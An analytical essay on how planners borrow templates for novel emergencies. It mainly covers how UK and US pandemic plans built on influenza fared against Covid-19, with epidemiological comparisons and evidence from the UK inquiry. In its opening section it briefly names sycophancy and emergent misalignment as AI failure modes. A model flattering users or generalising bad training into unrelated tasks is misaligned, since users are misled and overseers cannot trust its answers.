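# Choosing the wrong template when preparing for novel AI failures

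## What a planning template is, and how influenza differs from a coronavirus

Some of the emergencies that governments, hospitals and companies plan for will be of a kind nobody has dealt with before. Planners must still estimate how fast the trouble will spread, and decide how many hospital beds to keep ready and who has the authority to close what. They usually rely on a *template*, a known kind of event or system whose features they use to fill in what they do not know about a new one. Before 2020, national pandemic plans mostly used influenza as their template, but the virus that arrived was a coronavirus. People who plan for failures of artificial intelligence (AI) have also borrowed templates, including nuclear arms control, the safety levels of biological laboratories and the handling of cyber attacks.

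Suppose a family that has been through several winter power cuts prepares for the next emergency. It buys candles, blankets and three days' worth of tinned food, watches forecasts for ice and high wind, and agrees that everyone will stay indoors until the lights come back. Each of these choices rests on a *planning assumption*, a statement about the future danger that the plan takes as given. One is that the trouble will last three days. If it lasts six, the family needs twice the food but otherwise does the same things. Another is that the house will remain the safest place to be. This is a *critical assumption*, a planning assumption whose failure would require a different response, not just a larger or smaller one. If the next emergency is a flood, the family has to leave, and more candles won't help. A flood also differs from a power cut in its *failure mode*, the particular way in which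 a system goes wrong and causes harm. In a power cut, a line comes down and the heating stops, while in a flood, water comes in under the door.

From its power cuts, the family learned what to watch for, what to stockpile, and which responses are possible. Mistakes in the first two are fairly easy to spot because someone can check the cupboard. Mistakes in the third are harder to spot because nobody records the options they didn't think of.

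Pandemic planners took the same things from influenza. Blanco-Jimenez, who reviewed British and international plans for the London School of Economics, found that most of their measures were for detecting and assessing the disease and supplying protective equipment to health workers. The general public was to wash their hands, stay at home when ill and wait for a vaccine. The World Health Organization (WHO) issued guidance in 2019 that recommended neither home quarantine nor contact tracing. Several official reports had warned of gaps in these plans, including too few intensive-care beds, but according to Blanco-Jimenez, none listed the lack of stronger distancing measures as a gap or considered a national lockdown.

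AI planners face the same choice, but they have no past catastrophe of the right kind to draw on, so they have to borrow their warning signs, stockpiles and list of responses from another field. A nuclear template directs their attention to objects that inspectors can count, a laboratory template to containment, and a cyber template to keeping out intruders. Plans drawn from these fields made no provision for two failure modes that AI models have since shown, neither of which involves an intruder or an escape. One is sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. The other is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated tasks.

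### How an epidemic grows

The pandemic case is far better documented than the AI one, but it takes a little epidemiology to follow. The *basic reproduction number*, R0, is the average number of people to whom one infected person passes the disease in a population without immunity. An outbreak grows if R0 is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Once immunity or control measures have changed this average, epidemiologists call it R. The *generation time*, Tg, is the average interval between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. Since people rarely know exactly when they were infected, researchers often use the serial interval instead, which is the time from one patient's first symptoms to the first symptoms of someone they infected.

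R0 and the generation time (Tg) together determine how fast an epidemic grows. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, give a rough rule that the number of cases doubles in about ln(2) × Tg / (R0 − 1) days. A disease with an R0 of 3 and a generation time of nine days, which is close to SARS, the coronavirus disease of 2003, doubles in roughly 3.1 days. An influenza with an R0 of only 1.8 and a generation time of three days doubles in 2.6 days, so it spreads faster even though each patient infects fewer people.

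*Presymptomatic transmission* is infection passed on by someone who will develop symptoms but has none yet. *Asymptomatic transmission* comes from people who never develop symptoms. Fraser and colleagues combine the two in one quantity, θ (theta), the share of all transmission that comes from people who have no symptoms when they infect someone.

This share matters because the oldest control methods start with people who are visibly ill. Health officials isolate these patients. They also use *contact tracing* to find people whom a patient may have infected and quarantine them before they infect others. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* places tracing between two extremes. Acting only on known patients uses few resources but often fails to stop the disease, while acting on everybody, such as through mass vaccination, most likely contains it but is expensive. Tracing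 focuses on the people most likely to have undetected infections, and it helped to control smallpox and SARS.

### Three viruses compared

SARS, short for severe acute respiratory syndrome, emerged in China in late 2002 and was over by the summer of 2003, after 8,098 reported cases and 774 deaths. SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, is a close genetic relative. The shared name and ancestry make SARS look like the obvious template for Covid-19.

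The measurements are less clear-cut. *Estimates of the reproduction number for seasonal, pandemic, and zoonotic influenza* (Biggerstaff, Cauchemez and colleagues, 2014) collects estimates from 111 papers and reports median reproduction numbers of 1.80 for the 1918 pandemic, 1.65 for 1957, 1.80 for 1968 and 1.46 for 2009. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures* (World Health Organization Writing Group, 2006) describes how influenza and SARS differ in timing. *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing* (Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues, 2020) uses data from 40 pairs of patients in which one had very probably infected the other. *Comparing SARS-CoV-2 with SARS-CoV and influenza pandemics* (Petersen, Koopmans and colleagues, 2020) adds clinical data from the first half of 2020.

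| | Pandemic influenza | SARS (2003) | SARS-CoV-2 (early 2020) | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction number | 1.5–1.8 (medians of four pandemics) | 2–4 | 2.0–2.5 | Biggerstaff and colleagues; Fraser and colleagues; Ferretti and colleagues; Petersen and colleagues |
| Generation time or serial interval | 2–4 days | 8–10 days | 5 days | WHO Writing Group; Ferretti and colleagues |
| Transmission without symptoms (θ) | 30–50% | under 11% | about 56%, of which 46% presymptomatic | Fraser and colleagues; Ferretti and colleagues |
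| Peak amount of virus | first 1–3 days of illness | 6–11 days after first symptoms | around first symptoms | WHO Writing Group; Petersen and colleagues |
| Hospital care | 2009: one intensive-care admission per 5,500 infections | most patients caught the disease in hospital | 14% of hospital patients in a New York study needed intensive care; some patients elsewhere stayed there four weeks | Petersen and colleagues |
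| Children | often amplify the spread | rarely severely ill | rarely severely ill; role in spread unclear | WHO Writing Group; Petersen and colleagues |
| Drugs and vaccines at the start | antivirals, too few for everyone; in 2009 a vaccine after the first waves | none effective | none effective | WHO Writing Group; Fraser and colleagues; Petersen and colleagues |

The entries on hospital care measure different things and can only be compared loosely, but they suggest that planners can easily get the length of stay wrong. The number of occupied beds equals daily admissions multiplied by the average stay, so 100 admissions a day fill 700 beds if patients stay a week and 2,800 if they stay four. A planner who forecasts admissions correctly but underestimates the length of stay can still run out of beds. That mistake would do harm, but it would not be critical, because adding beds would fix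 it.

An error about θ is more fundamental, because θ determines whether isolating the sick can work at all. The evidence for θ was thin, especially for influenza. Fraser and colleagues derived their range of 30–50% from data on viral shedding and from an unpublished experiment in a Soviet laboratory. Two years later the WHO Writing Group found only one published report suggesting that influenza spreads before symptoms. It described 26 adults who bagged fertiliser together in New Zealand in 1991, but the man who probably infected the others already felt unwell at work.

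For SARS-CoV-2 the evidence was better and came quickly. *Temporal dynamics in viral shedding and transmissibility of COVID-19* (2020) estimated the presymptomatic share at 44% from 77 pairs of patients, close to the 46% of Ferretti and colleagues. But θ depends on control measures as well as on the virus. *Infectivity, susceptibility, and risk factors associated with SARS-CoV-2 transmission* found that the presymptomatic share in the Chinese province of Hunan was 51% before 24 January 2020 and 77% afterwards, when the authorities intensively traced contacts and isolated cases. Isolation prevents infections that would have occurred after symptoms began, so presymptomatic infections make up a larger share of those that remain.

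### When isolation and tracing can work

Fraser and colleagues asked under what conditions isolation brings R below 1, and for isolation alone the answer fits in one line. Without any control a patient infects R0 people. Of these, θ × R0 catch the disease while the patient has no symptoms, and isolation comes too late for them. The other (1 − θ) × R0 would catch it later, and isolation with an efficacy of ε prevents the fraction ε of those infections. Adding up what remains gives

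R = R0 × (1 − ε + εθ).

If isolation is perfect and immediate, ε equals 1 and the formula becomes R = R0 × θ. The outbreak then ends only if θ is smaller than 1/R0, which means that a patient must infect fewer than one other person, on average, before anyone can see that the patient is ill.

Suppose that SARS has an R0 of 3 and a θ of 10%, and that isolation is 90% effective. Each patient infects 0.3 people before symptoms. Without isolation they would infect another 2.7 afterwards, but isolation reduces this to 0.27. R is therefore 0.57, so a hundred patients infect 57 others, who infect about 32, and the outbreak fades. If θ is instead 40%, the middle of the range for influenza, and nothing else changes, each patient infects 1.2 people before symptoms and 0.18 afterwards. R is then 1.38, so a hundred patients infect 138 others, who infect about 190, and the outbreak grows even though hospitals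 isolate patients just as well as before.

This is essentially why planners came to regard SARS as containable and influenza as not. But the example gives both diseases the same R0. With the R0 of 1.8 that Biggerstaff and colleagues report for 1918, the result for influenza is 0.83, and isolation succeeds on paper. Fraser and colleagues were pessimistic about influenza partly because they allowed for an R0 of up to 21, far higher than that of any recorded pandemic. They had calculated that ceiling from a single outbreak in a boys' boarding school in 1978.

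The case against containing influenza thus rests less on θ itself than on practical problems such as delay. Someone who begins to feel feverish at work may well stay until the end of the day, and influenza patients shed most virus in the first days of illness. Any infection before isolation counts, in effect, towards θ. If delay raises this effective θ from 40% to an illustrative 70%, R rises from 0.83 to 1.31. A two-day delay did much less damage with SARS, because the amount of virus peaked about a week after the first symptoms.

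The other problem is finding the patients. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, National and Community Measures* (2006), the companion to the WHO Writing Group's article, cites a medical officer in the Canadian province of Alberta who concluded that compulsory home isolation in 1918 had reached only about 60% of patients. Doctors missed mild cases and families concealed others. At 60% efficacy and with no delay, R for influenza is 1.15, so the disease would keep spreading. SARS would also have kept spreading at that rate, with an R of 1.38, but its patients were usually ill enough to go to a hospital.

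Contact tracing changes which outbreaks can be controlled. Fraser and colleagues simulated its effect because they could not reduce it to a short formula. At low values of θ, isolation provides most of the control and tracing adds little. At very high values, as with HIV, neither is of much use. Tracing matters most in between, where it can cut transmission by up to a further factor of four, provided that isolation is more than 90% effective. For smallpox, which falls in this range, isolation at 90% does not guarantee control, but adding tracing does. These are best-case results, since the model traces every contact immediately and assumes that everyone in a community is equally likely to meet everyone else.

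WHO's advice followed the same reasoning. In the 2006 companion article, isolation and quarantine were expected to be "considerably less successful" against influenza than against SARS. WHO advised health authorities to trace and isolate aggressively and use antiviral drugs while a new influenza was still confined to a small area. Once WHO had declared a pandemic, tracing and isolation "should cease". As a safeguard, both the WHO Writing Group and Fraser and colleagues recommended measuring the new disease as soon as it began to spread between people. Fraser and colleagues thought the first few hundred cases would be enough to estimate R0 and θ.

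### Where SARS-CoV-2 falls

When Ferretti and colleagues made that measurement in March 2020, they found an R0 of 2.0. At that R0, even if every patient isolates at the first symptom, presymptomatic infections alone give an R of 0.92. Asymptomatic infections raise it to 1.12, though Ferretti and colleagues call their estimate of these speculative. Other early work pointed to a somewhat higher R0, with 13 of the 20 estimates in *A Systematic Review of COVID-19 Epidemiology Based on Current Evidence* lying between 2 and 3. With an R0 of 2.5, the same calculation gives an R of 1.4. Isolation alone could not have ended this epidemic, and adding manual contact tracing would not have been enough. Assuming a three-day delay before contacts are notified, Ferretti and colleagues found no combination of isolation and quarantine that brought R below 1. Instant notification by a phone app could do so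 if enough people used it.

SARS-CoV-2 is therefore much closer to influenza than to SARS on the quantity that decides whether isolation is enough. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), a report from the public inquiry into Britain's handling of Covid-19, lists asymptomatic infection as widespread for Covid-19 and for the influenza pandemics since 1918, but not for SARS. A country that had planned only for a second SARS would have waited for people to fall ill and acted too late. Influenza was the better guide to silent spread, which is in tension with Hallett's well-known verdict that the UK "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

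The influenza template was a poor guide to the time available. The coronavirus left five days between one infection and the next, which is short but longer than influenza's two to four, and every extra day helps contact tracers. Technology had changed too. Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, call R0 and θ a useful rule of thumb but list factors they leave out. One is mass testing, which finds infected people who have no symptoms and so weakens the link between a high θ and failure. They also point out that "controllable" may mean eliminating a disease locally, holding R below 1, or merely keeping severe cases under some limit, and that a disease can meet one of these standards and fail another.

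In 2004, Fraser and colleagues calculated when isolation and tracing are enough on their own. They wrote that diseases above this line would require additional measures, such as restrictions on movement. This does not imply that such diseases cannot be stopped. Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and China all pursued elimination of SARS-CoV-2, which lies above the line for isolation alone. The influenza plans had largely ruled out the additional measures in advance, as too disruptive or too weak to be worth using. A planner who worked from those plans would have found it hard to distinguish the finding that isolation would not contain a virus from the conclusion that nothing would.

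## The United Kingdom's influenza strategy in 2020

British planners had made that conclusion national policy in the Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011*. It was still the country's only pandemic strategy when the coronavirus arrived, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used it too. Its premise was that a new virus would spread through the population almost regardless of what officials did. By 23 March 2020 the government had abandoned the strategy and ordered people to stay at home, which no British plan had provided for. Most of the evidence for how this happened comes from the public inquiry under Heather Hallett, which could compel officials to hand over documents and testify.

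### From swine flu to the 2011 strategy

The strategy followed a pandemic that turned out to be mild. Swine flu, an H1N1 influenza, officially killed 457 people in the UK in 2009 and 2010 and had less impact than a typical influenza season. Many of the stockpiled vaccines and much of the protective equipment stayed in storage. Deirdre Hine, who led an independent review of the response in 2010, called it "proportionate and effective". But she warned that a more severe virus would probably have overwhelmed public health staff sooner, and that resources would then have gone to treating patients instead of containing the disease. Hallett believes the experience of 2009 gave governments a false sense of security.

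One of the planners' main tools was the *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the UK government's term for a challenging yet plausible version of a risk, which officials use to decide how large their preparations should be. Hine also feared that people would mistake this one planning scenario for a prediction. The review's leading recommendation was that ministers decide early in a pandemic how to keep their response in proportion to the risk.

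The Department of Health published a draft strategy for consultation in March 2011 and the final version in November. It replaced a 2007 framework that was also for influenza, according to NRIC's *UK influenza pandemic preparedness strategy 2011* (2011), an abstract in an online library on infection control. The department took its figures from 20th-century influenza. It assumed that up to half the population would fall ill, in one or more waves lasting 15 weeks, and that 1% to 4% of those with symptoms would need hospital care and up to 2.5% would die. The UK had about 67 million people in 2020, so these assumptions implied up to 67 million × 0.5 × 0.025 = 837,500 deaths. The aim was to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks, which would mean 5,000 to 7,500 deaths a day during those three weeks.

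These figures were severe. Hallett's table of past epidemics gives a fatality ratio of 2.5–10% for the pandemic of 1918, but no more than 0.2% for those of 1957 and 1968, so the Department of Health had in effect planned for something close to 1918. It wanted local planners and central government to use the same numbers, even if they were uncertain, to avoid confusion. According to *Planning assumptions for pandemic influenza preparedness* (2011), a government notice, the influenza modellers went over the derivation of the worst case with a group that advised the government's Chief Scientific Adviser on unlikely events with a high impact. There seems to have been less discussion of whether influenza should be the only pandemic in the strategy. Sally Davies, the Chief Medical Officer for England from 2010 to 2019, could not recall any debate about including others.

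The numbers determined the scale of the preparations, but the kind of response depended on the assumption that attempts to contain a new virus would almost certainly fail, both in the country where it emerged and after it reached the UK. The department expected local measures against the spread to have only limited or partial success, and it warned planners not to rely on them to gain time. The government would encourage healthy people to carry on with their normal lives, advise the sick to stay at home, and trust the public to comply, using legal force only as a last resort.

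Two strategies go further than this. *Mitigation* means slowing an epidemic while accepting that it will spread, so that hospitals face a lower and later peak. *Suppression* means pushing infections down until the epidemic shrinks. The department described the effectiveness of mitigation as "not certain" and did not mention suppression.

The plan depended on the belief that nobody could contain a new virus. If the death rate had been half what officials expected, they could have prepared fewer mortuary places and kept the rest of the plan, but they needed a different plan if it was possible to stop the spread.

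### Two scenarios with nothing between them

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, assessed the major risks to the country and represented each group of risks by a single reasonable worst-case scenario. It had two scenarios for infectious diseases. One was pandemic influenza, and the other covered every other emerging disease, but only on the scale of a *high consequence infectious disease*, the government's term for an illness that typically kills a large share of its patients and needs a specialist response. The table uses Hallett's figures to compare the 2019 versions of both scenarios with Covid-19.

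| | Pandemic influenza, 2019 scenario | Other emerging disease, 2019 scenario | Covid-19 in the UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| People ill | 32.8 million | 2,000 | 22 million official cases |
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 | over 225,000 by June 2023 |
| Control measures | not counted | basic contact tracing controls the outbreak | legal restrictions, mass testing, later vaccines |

The influenza scenario has 820,000 deaths, 4,100 times as many as the 200 in the scenario for other diseases. Part of this difference comes from how officials treated control measures. They left these measures out of the influenza scenario because their effect would depend on the virus, but they assumed that contact tracing would work against other diseases. Nobody had worked through the case of a new disease, such as Covid-19, that spreads as widely as influenza and that a government tries to stop.

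In February 2013 the expert Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens advised that another emerging respiratory disease was likely, but that beyond this "no estimate of likelihood or impact" was possible yet. Without such an estimate, the health department based the lower figure solely on data from the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003. Hallett calls this a significant error because it led everyone who used the assessment to believe that a disease other than influenza would not spread well enough to cause a pandemic.

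Preparations were thin even for SARS. Between 2008 and 2019, the risk assessments repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for the disease. Hallett asked the government for the plan but never received it, and she is not satisfied that it ever existed. She obtained only interim plans that two health agencies had written for their own use, one for SARS in 2003 and one for MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome), another coronavirus disease, in 2014.

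The method of estimating likelihood also favoured influenza. In 2018 officials told Matt Hancock, the incoming health secretary, that the chance of a pandemic was 3% in any year, because there had been three in the 20th century. All three were influenza, so this method could not be used to estimate the chance of a pandemic caused by anything else. Hallett's table begins a little earlier, with the "Russian flu" of 1889 to 1894, which killed about 132,000 people in the UK and may have been caused by a coronavirus.

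Katharine Hammond, who directed the Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, defended the approach. She told the inquiry that nobody can plan for everything, and that the system was meant to identify useful capabilities that officials could adapt quickly. Her unit "did not realistically have the capacity" to develop several pandemic scenarios. Limited capacity is a fair concern, but adding a third scenario would not have required a plan for every conceivable virus. SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses could cause severe outbreaks, and in 2018 WHO listed both among its research priorities, together with "Disease X", a placeholder for an unknown infection. Several witnesses and departments described Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event beyond reasonable expectation, but Hallett rejects that description, and this evidence supports her.

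### Tracing, testing, borders and eight beds

The split into two scenarios gave officials a reason to keep every tool for stopping a disease at a small scale. Such tools were of little use in the influenza scenario, since the virus would spread anyway, and were useful for only a few patients in the SARS scenario.

Isolation beds are the clearest example. In March 2015 an exercise in England tested how hospitals would handle Ebola, then spreading in West Africa. The specialist centres were confident that they could treat one patient but foresaw serious problems with several. The National Health Service (NHS) in England then set up a programme for high consequence infectious diseases and commissioned four centres for airborne ones. Each centre routinely provided two beds, eight in all for England, which was too few even for the 2,000 casualties in the government's own scenario.

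Contact tracing followed the same pattern. After Ebola, hospital doctors who found a case were to inform the local health protection team, which would follow up the patient's contacts. Duncan Selbie, who ran Public Health England from 2012 to 2020, told the inquiry that the agency used "large scale" to mean a few hundred cases. It had never planned to carry out mass testing or tracing. At a meeting of the government's influenza modellers in January 2017, the agency acknowledged that laboratory capacity might run short in a future outbreak. It was confident that it had done all it could about this and thought it was unlikely to turn to private laboratories. According to Selbie, nobody took steps to expand capacity before the pandemic.

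In September 2016 the health department's board recognised that it would face "significant issues" if it had to track or quarantine thousands of people. Officials had begun to study how East Asian countries organised quarantine, but the department paused this work to free staff for other tasks, and it was still paused in 2020.

The UK had some recent experience of health screening at its borders. During the Ebola outbreak, Public Health England screened travellers at airports where more than 97% of the relevant passengers arrived. A review in 2017 found that no document described how the many bodies with health duties at ports should work together. The agency wrote a description of their roles. In November 2019 the health department agreed to a programme that included emergency plans for all significant ports, exercises to test them, and quarantine facilities, but the pandemic began before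 any of it was finished.

The Treasury had no plan either. George Osborne, the finance minister from 2010 to 2016, said it had not planned for telling a whole population to stay at home for months, and as far as he knew, no other Western finance ministry had. A Treasury official argued that it did not have enough staff to plan in detail for every contingency. Hallett accepts that a prescriptive plan would have been of limited use, but she thinks the Treasury could have set out its main options for pandemics of different types and severity. The government later estimated that it would spend more than £376 billion as a result of Covid-19.

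### Exercises Alice and Cygnus

Governments can test their plans in simulated emergencies, and in 2016 the UK held one for each of its two scenarios.

Exercise Alice took place in London in February 2016. Officials from the health department, the NHS and Public Health England worked through a simulated outbreak of MERS that began with three patients in hospital and grew to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. They discussed protective equipment, trained staff and beds, and asked how South Korea had handled its MERS outbreak the year before. They also debated at length whether to restrict the movement of people who had been exposed but had no symptoms. The options included quarantine in hotels and designated sites, but the participants thought it more pragmatic to ask people to isolate at home, with daily contact from health specialists.

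The exercise produced 12 actions. They included developing a MERS test and a plan to produce it on a larger scale, writing a briefing on South Korea, and comparing the costs and benefits of quarantine and voluntary isolation. The health department was responsible for assigning these tasks but did not assign them. Christopher Wormald, its most senior official, told the inquiry that some had been partly carried out. The briefing on South Korea and the planning for quarantine were not completed.

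Exercise Cygnus, in October, was far larger. Over three days more than 950 people took part, from the health department and 12 other government departments, the NHS, the devolved governments, eight of the 42 local emergency partnerships and six prisons. They held four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee. The scenario was an influenza pandemic in its seventh week, affecting up to half the population and causing 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. The organisers concluded that the country's plans, policies and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals, social care and the services that handle the dead could not expand enough, and many participants relied on their memories of the 2009 pandemic instead of the plans.

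These findings were useful, but the design of the two exercises limited what anyone could learn. Alice stopped at 50 cases, so the participants never reached the point at which tracing breaks down. Cygnus started in the seventh week, when the virus had already spread everywhere, so the participants could not try to prevent its spread. No British exercise before 2020, including these two, tested mass testing, mass contact tracing, compulsory distancing or a lockdown. Officials in the health department and Public Health England had the results of both exercises but did not combine them to ask how they would slow a new disease as hard to trace as influenza.

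In February 2017, ministers on the Cabinet sub-committee responsible for threats such as pandemics agreed to consider keeping non-essential workers at home, to plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and to look at "more radical measures" to control transmission. The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which officials set up the next month, left all three out of its work plan. It concentrated on coping with a pandemic's effects, including choosing which patients to treat, replacing absent workers and managing the dead. The sub-committee never met again, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

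In November 2018 and again a year later, health department officials noted that the 2011 strategy needed a "refresh", but they meant only minor changes.

### January to March 2020

The first scientific meetings on the new virus show how the influenza figures entered the response. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which coordinates scientific advice to the government in a crisis, met on 22 January. The minutes, *Precautionary SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus (WN-CoV)* (2020), record that testing in Wuhan, China, was overwhelmed and that there were almost certainly many more cases than China had reported. SAGE thought that a reasonable worst case "cannot be made reliably" under these circumstances.

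On 28 January, SAGE made the government's influenza modelling group its formal sub-group for the outbreak (*Second SAGE meeting on Wuhan Coronavirus, 28 January 2020*, 2020). It also agreed to base the worst case for the UK on pandemic influenza planning, and asked the health department to develop it from the existing influenza assumptions. SAGE adjusted those assumptions by specifying a reproduction number of 2.5, the middle of the estimates then available, and by assuming that some people who had returned from China were infectious.

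At the time this was a sensible way to get numbers quickly. Hospitals could not wait for good data from Wuhan, and an influenza pandemic without a vaccine or specific treatment was bad enough to make them prepare on a large scale. According to minutes published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), Christopher Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, told a government meeting early in the outbreak that the virus would either remain confined to China or cause something like a pandemic that also affected the UK. He described the worst case as similar to the one for influenza and put its likelihood at 10%, a figure that SAGE had not agreed.

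The greater risk was that planners would carry over ideas about how to respond to influenza along with the numbers. At two meetings in February, SAGE agreed that the government should keep planning with influenza assumptions, and at one it added that better data could modify them. It also judged that shutting public transport or restricting public gatherings would probably not meaningfully delay the spread. This view was close to the 2011 strategy's, although SAGE presented it as a reading of current evidence, and some of its members may well have reached it independently.

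The scientists had considered the differences between the viruses. *SAGE meetings, February 2020* (2022) lists a paper from 28 January on whether people without symptoms were infectious, and another from 10 February titled "Influenza vs COVID planning assumptions". But in March, the UK Government (2020) and the devolved administrations published an action plan that was still based on experience with other infectious diseases and "our influenza pandemic preparedness work".

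On 16 March the government advised people to isolate if they were ill, to quarantine with sick household members, and to keep their distance from others. On 23 March it announced a legal order to stay at home. Hancock told the inquiry that the government had dropped the 2011 strategy because it was "woefully inadequate". Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, called its replacement "an ad hoc public health intervention contrived in real time". There were no guidelines for when to begin a lockdown and no clear expectations of what it would achieve.

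Hallett's second report, published in November 2025, covers the decisions of this period. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) summarises it. Hallett concludes that all four governments did "too little, too late". She finds that a mandatory lockdown was already unavoidable by the time they first considered it, and that they should have imposed it a week earlier. Modelling suggests that a lockdown on or immediately after 16 March would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by about 23,000.

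A week would matter so much because infections could multiply by four to eight in that time. With five days between infections and an R0 of 2.0 to 2.5, the rule of thumb from Fraser and colleagues gives a doubling time of 2.3 to 3.5 days. Actual growth was probably slower after 16 March, because many people were following the government's advice, and the estimate of 23,000 depends on how much slower the modellers assumed it was.

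That estimate also measures the effect of one week's delay, not of using influenza as a template. Hallett attributes the delay to a failure to appreciate the threat, made worse by misleading assurances from the health department and a widespread belief that the UK was well prepared. The template contributed to at least that belief. In 2019 the UK had ranked among the best-prepared countries in the world, but Hallett points out in her first report that it was prepared only to carry out the 2011 strategy. Nobody can say how many of the seven days of delay were due to this confidence.

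### Was it the wrong pandemic?

The UK was not ready for an influenza pandemic either, though Hallett's verdict that it prepared for the wrong pandemic could suggest that it was. In 2016 the organisers of Exercise Cygnus found that the country could not cope with severe influenza. The board that was supposed to fix this lacked resources or did not meet for much of the next three years.

It was reasonable to put influenza first. Whitty told the inquiry that it was the biggest predictable risk from any pathogen, and experts throughout the Western world had given the same advice. Hallett agrees that it was and remains the greatest pandemic risk, but she criticises officials for preparing for it to the effective exclusion of everything else. Replacing the influenza plan with a coronavirus plan in 2011 would have been a poor decision given the risks known then, even though it would have happened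 to suit the pandemic in 2020.

Hancock argued that the UK had "a strategy for dealing with the disastrous effect of a pandemic" instead of one for preventing that effect, and that this flawed doctrine was a significantly bigger error than planning for influenza instead of a coronavirus. He had an interest in blaming a doctrine he had inherited. He had been health secretary for 18 months before the virus arrived, and Hallett counts him among those responsible for leaving the strategy unexamined. But his predecessor, Jeremy Hunt, agreed with him, and Whitty said he "half" agreed. Whitty believed officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but were right to have a practical plan for when everything else failed.

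Others had made the same complaint before the pandemic, when they had no blame to avoid. After a SARS exercise in Northern Ireland in December 2003, the organisers called for more discussion of how to prevent the initial spread, not only how to deal with its impact. In 2013 Mark Walport, then the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, wrote to the prime minister that officials used the national risk assessment fairly well for handling emergencies but only "variably" for preventing them. He raised the point twice more in 2014 and told the inquiry that he had begun to sound like a broken record.

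The two errors can be compared by imagining only one of them corrected. If a virus like that of 1918 had arrived in 2020, the planners would have been right about the virus, but their aim would still have been to cope with several hundred thousand deaths. They also had a coronavirus scenario, based on SARS, for which they had provided eight beds and a tracing system for a few hundred cases. Knowing the right family of virus did not help them, because they did not ask how to stop a disease that spreads widely. This supports Hancock, as does Hallett's list of the strategy's flaws, which puts the failure to consider prevention before the focus on a single type of pandemic.

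The two errors are connected, however. Planners had come to see influenza as uncontrollable, and when they used it to represent all pandemics, they applied that judgement to viruses they had not yet measured. Woolhouse put it mildly when he called influenza "an imperfect model for Covid-19". The template was fairly good for estimating how many people might fall ill and die. It was much worse for deciding which responses were possible, and the planners had not flagged their assumption about those responses as one that needed checking.

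The opposite criticism is that the government's real mistake was to drop its plan. Hallett acknowledges that some people think a government should never impose a lockdown, and they can point to merits in the 2011 strategy. She commends its objectives for including limits on harm to society and the economy as well as to health. The department had also written that plans should be flexible enough for a range of scenarios and that officials could adapt them to a disease such as SARS. Nobody tried to adapt them in 2020, so the strategy never had a proper test. Its replacement also had serious gaps. None of the four governments had a strategy for ending the first lockdown when they began it, and they had not looked closely enough at its likely effects on schoolchildren, vulnerable people or the economy.

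But there was little in the strategy for them to adapt. Its section on proportionate responses mostly described what to expect in a mild, moderate or severe pandemic and offered few options for action. A government that had kept to it in late March would have continued to rely mainly on advice while infections rose. Hallett rejects the criticism that the lockdown of 23 March was wrong, because she judges that an unacceptable number of people would have died if the virus had kept spreading at that rate. She also thinks that earlier restrictions might have made that lockdown shorter or even unnecessary. If so, the critics are partly right about the harm done by improvising, but the remedy would have been a plan with stronger measures that officials could use early. The Department of Health's strategy, which formally remained in place until March 2026, contained no such measures.

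## Influenza plans in the United States, New Zealand and Sweden

The United States, New Zealand, Sweden, Norway and Denmark also began 2020 with influenza plans. That year, Covid-19 killed about 350,000 people in the United States, which has 330 million inhabitants, but only 25 in New Zealand, which has five million. Sweden imposed few legal restrictions and had a lower death rate than the UK but a much higher one than Norway or Denmark. The template alone cannot explain such different results, because these governments also differed in how well they carried out their plans and how soon they abandoned them. A rough way to separate these causes is to ask whether each failure would also have happened in an influenza pandemic.

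### The American plan and its rehearsal

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote its first pandemic influenza plan in 2005. HHS had prepared only for a very severe pandemic, so it had no specific guidance for the milder one in 2009. An update, *Pandemic Influenza Plan* (2017), estimates deaths in moderate, severe and very severe pandemics. The estimates range from 48,000 to 1.93 million if 20% to 30% of Americans fall ill and nobody takes countermeasures. The planners had learned from 2009 to vary the severity, but every pandemic in this range was still influenza.

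HHS assumed that people would fall ill about two days after infection and could infect others for up to one day before that. Each patient would infect one or two people, and children would probably spread the virus most. These short intervals left little time for contact tracing, and HHS relied mainly on medicines. The government had stockpiled antiviral drugs and vaccines against strains of bird influenza, and manufacturers could make influenza vaccine for every American. HHS aimed to have the first doses of a new vaccine within 12 weeks. It also expected this capacity to help against other new diseases.

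Until a vaccine arrived, people would have to slow the virus by changing their behaviour. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, published *Community Mitigation Guidelines to Prevent Pandemic Influenza* (2017), which advises local health departments on how to do this for up to six months. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the CDC advised healthy people against wearing masks in public and asked only those with symptoms to isolate at home. Neither the CDC nor other federal planners had provided for mass testing or long compulsory lockdowns.

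From 13 to 16 August 2019, HHS rehearsed its response in an exercise called Crimson Contagion, with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes a scenario in which tourists catch a new H7N9 influenza in China and carry it home on their flights, with the first American case appearing in Chicago. In the scenario, 110 million people were forecast to fall ill, 7.7 million to need hospital care and 586,000 to die. This was quite a good estimate of the scale of Covid-19, which had killed more than a million Americans by mid-2022.

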